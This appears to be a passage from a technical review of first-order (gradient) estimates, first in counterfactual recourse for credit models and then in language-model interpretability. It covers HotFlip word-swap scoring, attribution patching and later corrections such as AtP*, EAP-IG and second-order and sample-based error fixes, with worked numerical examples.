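CURE, a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises changes in the gradient over a short step. The simplest alternative, a network with ordinary softplus activations and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), matched the low-curvature network with no extra training time.

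Adding the gradient penalty gives the lowest curvature, but this helps linear counterfactuals less than the table suggests. An attack of length 0.1 roughly halved the accuracy of both the standard and the low-curvature network, so their typical distance to the boundary is about 0.1. With the gradient penalty, the distance is a little over 0.2. Multiplying these distances by the curvatures gives a Cd of about 27 for the standard network, 7 for the low-curvature one and at least 5 with the gradient penalty. The longer step offsets most of the further reduction in curvature. These figures are rough because Srinivas and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at the images themselves, but all three are far above 1/2, so none of these networks is close to having a guaranteed linear step.

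### What adversarial training does to recourse

Adversarial training makes networks smoother when its attacks are strong enough, but it can also make recourse harder, because it trains a network to keep its decision when the input changes slightly. In the table above, it reduced the gradient length from 19.7 to 8.0, which would make the linear estimate of the distance about two and a half times as large for the same gap in score.

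Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, tested this on German credit, Adult and COMPAS data. They trained logistic regressions and small ReLU networks to withstand attacks of increasing size, up to 0.3, then ran several recourse methods on them. Recourse required larger changes to the input as the networks became more robust, and always larger changes than on the ordinary network. Validity also fell, averaging zero for training attacks above 0.2.

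That zero doesn't prove that nobody had recourse, because each search had a limited budget and the counterfactuals had moved further away. The rise in cost is better supported, but it too rests only on the experiments, because the theorems bound the difference in cost but don't show which network has the higher cost. The theorem for linear models also starts from the faulty formula in the preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

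*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that making a network robust need not force people to make larger changes to get the outcome they want. The method generates counterfactuals during training and compares them with real members of the desired class. It raises the network's output for the real examples and lowers it for the counterfactuals, so that unrealistic changes no longer produce the desired classification. For features that people can't change, it ignores any difference between the counterfactuals and the real examples, which should push the network to rely on other features. It also reuses the slightly changed inputs from early in each counterfactual search as adversarial examples.

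Robustness to attacks improved on all nine datasets. With selected features protected, the average cost of a counterfactual fell by 18%. It fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit but rose by 18% on data about credit card defaults and by 35% on handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the increases to the extra distance that realistic counterfactuals require.

Reduced reliance on protected features doesn't explain the lower counterfactual costs well. On Give Me Some Credit, where the cost fell most, measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0.00, but the cost rose. The mechanism remains unclear because the sensitivity measure is based on Integrated Gradients, which can misrepresent how a network responds to a change. The study doesn't test linearised counterfactuals.

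### Changing decisions to make them explainable

All these methods change the model that makes the decisions, so some people will get a different decision. In the running example, driving β to 0 in the shifted softplus turns the score into 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.6, which makes linear advice exact for everyone. But the score of an applicant with average income and a job tenure of 3.5 rises from −0.25 to +0.15, so the bank approves a loan it would have refused. Retraining would adjust the other weights, but it wouldn't restore every decision. If the original network was right about this applicant, she may be unable to repay the loan.

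Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply, as mentioned earlier, that applicants shouldn't bear the whole burden of robust recourse. Regularisation moves part of it to the bank by making its predictions less accurate. Ganesh and colleagues describe recourse as an implicit contract between the two sides, which supports asking the bank to contribute. But lower accuracy also harms creditworthy applicants whom the new model wrongly refuses and borrowers who default.

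The objection is therefore strong against a result like Ross's on COMPAS, where the network lost nearly all its ability to predict, but much weaker where accuracy stays the same. Srinivas and colleagues' standard network had a curvature of 271 and their more linear one 25, at almost equal accuracy, so much of the standard network's curvature did little or nothing to improve its predictions. A bank choosing between equally accurate networks has a good reason to prefer the more linear one. Such networks can still decide many cases differently, so the bank should also count how many people are affected and check whether they belong disproportionately to one group.

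If regularisation lowers accuracy only slightly, the bank should also ask whether it needs a neural network. A linear model has no approximation error, and on the COMPAS data in RecourseBench it was nearly as accurate as the network. Regularising a network makes more sense when the network is much more accurate than a linear model and keeps most of that advantage after regularisation.

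## Linear estimates of word and activation changes in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Its score is a differentiable function of these numbers, so multiplying the gradient by the change in the embeddings gives a linear estimate of how the score changes. But a word can't be changed by a small amount, as an applicant's income can be raised by £100, because no word lies 1% of the way from "dull" to "gripping".

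### Scoring a word swap

To estimate the effect of replacing one word with another, take the gradient of the score with respect to the old word's embedding and multiply it by the difference between the two embeddings:

estimated change = ∇f(e_old)·(e_new − e_old).

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for single characters and then extended it to words. The method differentiates with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The estimate is the derivative for the new word minus the derivative for the old one. Differentiating with respect to the embedding gives the same number, because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one embedding.

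One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position. For a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is enough to estimate the effects of about a million single-token swaps. Exact scores would need a forward pass for every swap (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). HotFlip estimates the change in the training loss, but the difference between two logits is better for a counterfactual, for the reasons given earlier.

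*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same product to divide a text's reward among its tokens. A model gives the whole text one reward, and the method estimates each token's share by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and a baseline embedding.

### Why the candidates have to be rerun

Suppose a classifier judges the review "The plot was dull", and its score depends on the last word's embedding (a, b) as

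f = 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.4·max(0, a) − 0.7.

Suppose "dull" is (−2, 1), which gives a score of −1.5, and the "positive" class starts at a score of 0. The gradient at "dull" is (0.5, 0.2).

| New word | Embedding | Predicted score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | (2, 2) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| moving | (0, 5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The estimate ranks "gripping" first, but only "moving" changes the decision. Running the model on each sentence in a shortlist drawn up from the estimates corrects such errors.

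Swapping one word for another, like changing from renting to owning a home, is a large jump across values that never occur in the training data. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) approximates sensitivity to tiny changes by replacing a token with one of its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, since text allows no smaller change. Ranking words by the linear estimate makes the problem worse, because the estimate grows in proportion to the distance moved. Among words that lie in the same direction, the furthest one ranks highest, and that is where the Taylor remainder can be largest.

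Adding the estimates for several swaps is even riskier. In "not good", replacing "not" with "very" makes the phrase positive, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". The sum of the two estimates would predict a strongly positive phrase, but making both swaps gives "very bad". HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap, so the second estimate can account for the first swap. It keeps the b best partial edits at each step (a beam search), so r swaps take about b × r forward and backward passes.

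*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) used HotFlip to produce counterfactual explanations and found that it performed poorly with whole tokens. Results improved substantially with a small change to the search that forced edits derived from the same text to alter different positions. The paper suggests the original settings suited characters, where each position has far fewer possible replacements.

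The gradient also doesn't indicate whether the new sentence makes sense. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted edits that preserve the meaning, so they required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other constraints, they could change the classifier's decision for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. They excluded swaps such as "good" to "bad" because the decision should change in that case. Counterfactual explanations need such swaps, so the 2% figure is a poor estimate of how often a one-word counterfactual exists. For explanations, it makes more sense to drop the similarity constraint and keep the part-of-speech constraint. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that methods borrowed from adversarial research tend to score poorly on plausibility.

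A newer approach asks a language model to write the counterfactual instead of using gradients. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model classifies a text, edits it as little as possible so that the label should flip, and then classifies the edited version. A gradient-based shortlist needs the same final check.

### Replacing an activation

Researchers also ask which components of a language model produce a given answer. A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The numbers a component outputs are its activation.

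Activation patching tests a component directly. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, one that names Barcelona and asks for the country, and a contrasting one that names Beijing. The experimenter runs the model on both, then reruns the Barcelona prompt, replacing one component's activation a with its value a′ from the Beijing prompt. If the score for "Spain" falls sharply, the component matters for the answer. Each component requires a separate run, and a model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

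Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the first-order estimate

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a)·(a′ − a).

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every component in the model, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients.

A linear estimate of an activation change answers a counterfactual question about how the output would have differed if one component had behaved as it did on a contrasting prompt. That prompt fixes the change in advance, so the method doesn't search for the nearest input that crosses a decision boundary, and an error in the estimate affects only how important the component looks. There may be no text that would change only that component, so a large effect doesn't tell a user what to write differently.

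#### A gate that the gradient misses

Suppose a component controls a sigmoid gate, which lets information through when its output is near 1 and blocks it when its output is near 0. On the original prompt, the gate's logit is 6 and its output is 0.9975. The patch lowers the logit by 12, to −6, which lowers the output to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.00247, so the linear estimate of the change is 0.00247 × (−12), or about −0.03. The estimate makes the component look nearly irrelevant, even though the patch closes the gate almost completely.

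Using the gradient from the other prompt doesn't help, because the sigmoid is just as flat at −6. The slope at the midpoint is 0.25, which gives an estimate of −3, about three times the actual change.

### Corrections from 2024

Kramár and colleagues found this kind of saturation in attention. An attention head uses a softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score is the product of a query from one token and a key from another, and when only one key changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid curve like the gate's. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key and linearises only the rest of the model. In the example, it would multiply the real change in the gate's output, −0.995, by the gradient with respect to that output. Correcting for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

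They also found components that the estimate missed because large effects cancelled. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers. One missed neuron had a direct effect 12.2 times as large as its total effect. If the total effect is scaled to 1, the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, so overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% brings the estimated total close to 0. Another missed neuron had a ratio of 5.35. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

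Their remedy, GradDrop, removes the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a separate estimate for each removal and averages the absolute values. Effects that would otherwise cancel out then show up in some of the estimates. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the extra computation. It is less useful when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

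Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, where even plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried. They recommend running real activation patching on the components with the largest estimates. This reveals overestimated effects but doesn't find components that the estimates missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest missed effect. They tested only how well the estimates rank components, so their results don't show how close the estimated effect sizes are to the real ones.

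#### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which deals with flat gradients by averaging. The method blends the embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and multiplies the average gradient by the change in activation. For the gate, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced logits from −3.6 to 6 gives an estimate of −0.98, close to the actual change of −0.995.

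They used it to find circuits, small sets of connections between components that account for the model's behaviour on a task. GPT-2 small, the model they studied most, has 32,491 connections. They call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the contrasting prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means performance is unchanged.

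On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain gradient (EAP). When the model had to name a capital's country, they were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. When it had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. On the task of working out who received an object in a sentence with two names, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

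EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but its average error was not consistently lower, so the improvement doesn't show that the estimates became accurate. One reason may be that blending the prompts changes every component at once, whereas a patch changes only one, and using more blends would not remove that difference. Averaging the gradients from the two prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. This average would still give −0.03 for the gate, so components that, like the gate, are saturated on both prompts may not have mattered much in those tasks.

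### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with five models and four tasks. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which components to mask located circuits best. Several newer methods keep the same product but change the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing an output's score back through the network, and leaves the forward pass unchanged (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the attention softmax, among other steps.

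Small implementation differences matter in such comparisons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that one benchmark version of EAP-IG, run with a single step, takes its gradient at the contrasting prompt, while plain EAP takes it at the original. For a sigmoid gate whose logit falls from 6 to 0, the estimated change in output is −0.015 using the gradient at the original prompt and −1.5 using the gradient at the contrasting prompt. The actual change is −0.498.

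#### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure errors in the estimated sizes directly. They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate using only the component's curvature gave errors above 750%.

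Their correction adds half the second derivative along the change, δᵀHδ/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives for the whole network. An extra backward pass per component computes this term without building H. For the gate, the corrected estimate is −0.21, still far too small in magnitude. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.991.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Integrated gradients here averages the gradient over ten points along each component's own change. The name task is the two-name task described above.

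| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

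Zhang and Wang left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. GIM's results are poor partly because it is designed to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate the effects of single components accurately. On Pythia-410M, one corrected step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation.

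In theory, using five steps should shrink the bound on the remaining Taylor error by a factor of 25. On factual questions, however, the error on Gemma-2-9B only fell from 57.0% to 56.9%, so something other than smooth curvature probably causes most of it. The network may change too abruptly for five steps to capture, or the gradient may correspond to a slightly different intervention from the one measured.

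To decide which components need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The gate's ratio is 6, so this test would flag it. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded half the real effect, but only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th when its real rank was 7th. The test flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

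#### Learning the error from a few real patches

Errors of this kind often follow a pattern. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. Errors on a single prompt also tended to have the same sign. The paper's method actually patches a small, varied sample of components and adds the median error from that sample to every unchecked estimate. It uses its remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates.

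On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction used 256 real patches per layer and lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

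Learning each component's typical error on some prompts and correcting for it on others cut the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%, without any real patches on the new prompts. On the name task, the same correction raised the error by 52% for one of the two models, so it needs checking on some new prompts before anyone relies on it.

#### Where the estimate works and where it fails

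*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) swaps a model's whole internal state at the position where the answer is read out, and finds that a linear estimate using gradients from the midpoint of the change comes close to the real effect. Attention saturation matters little in this case, since 90% of the effect remains when the attention weights are held fixed.

Attribution patching can give poor estimates in models that control robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and real patching effects in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the direction named in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the real effect was negative.
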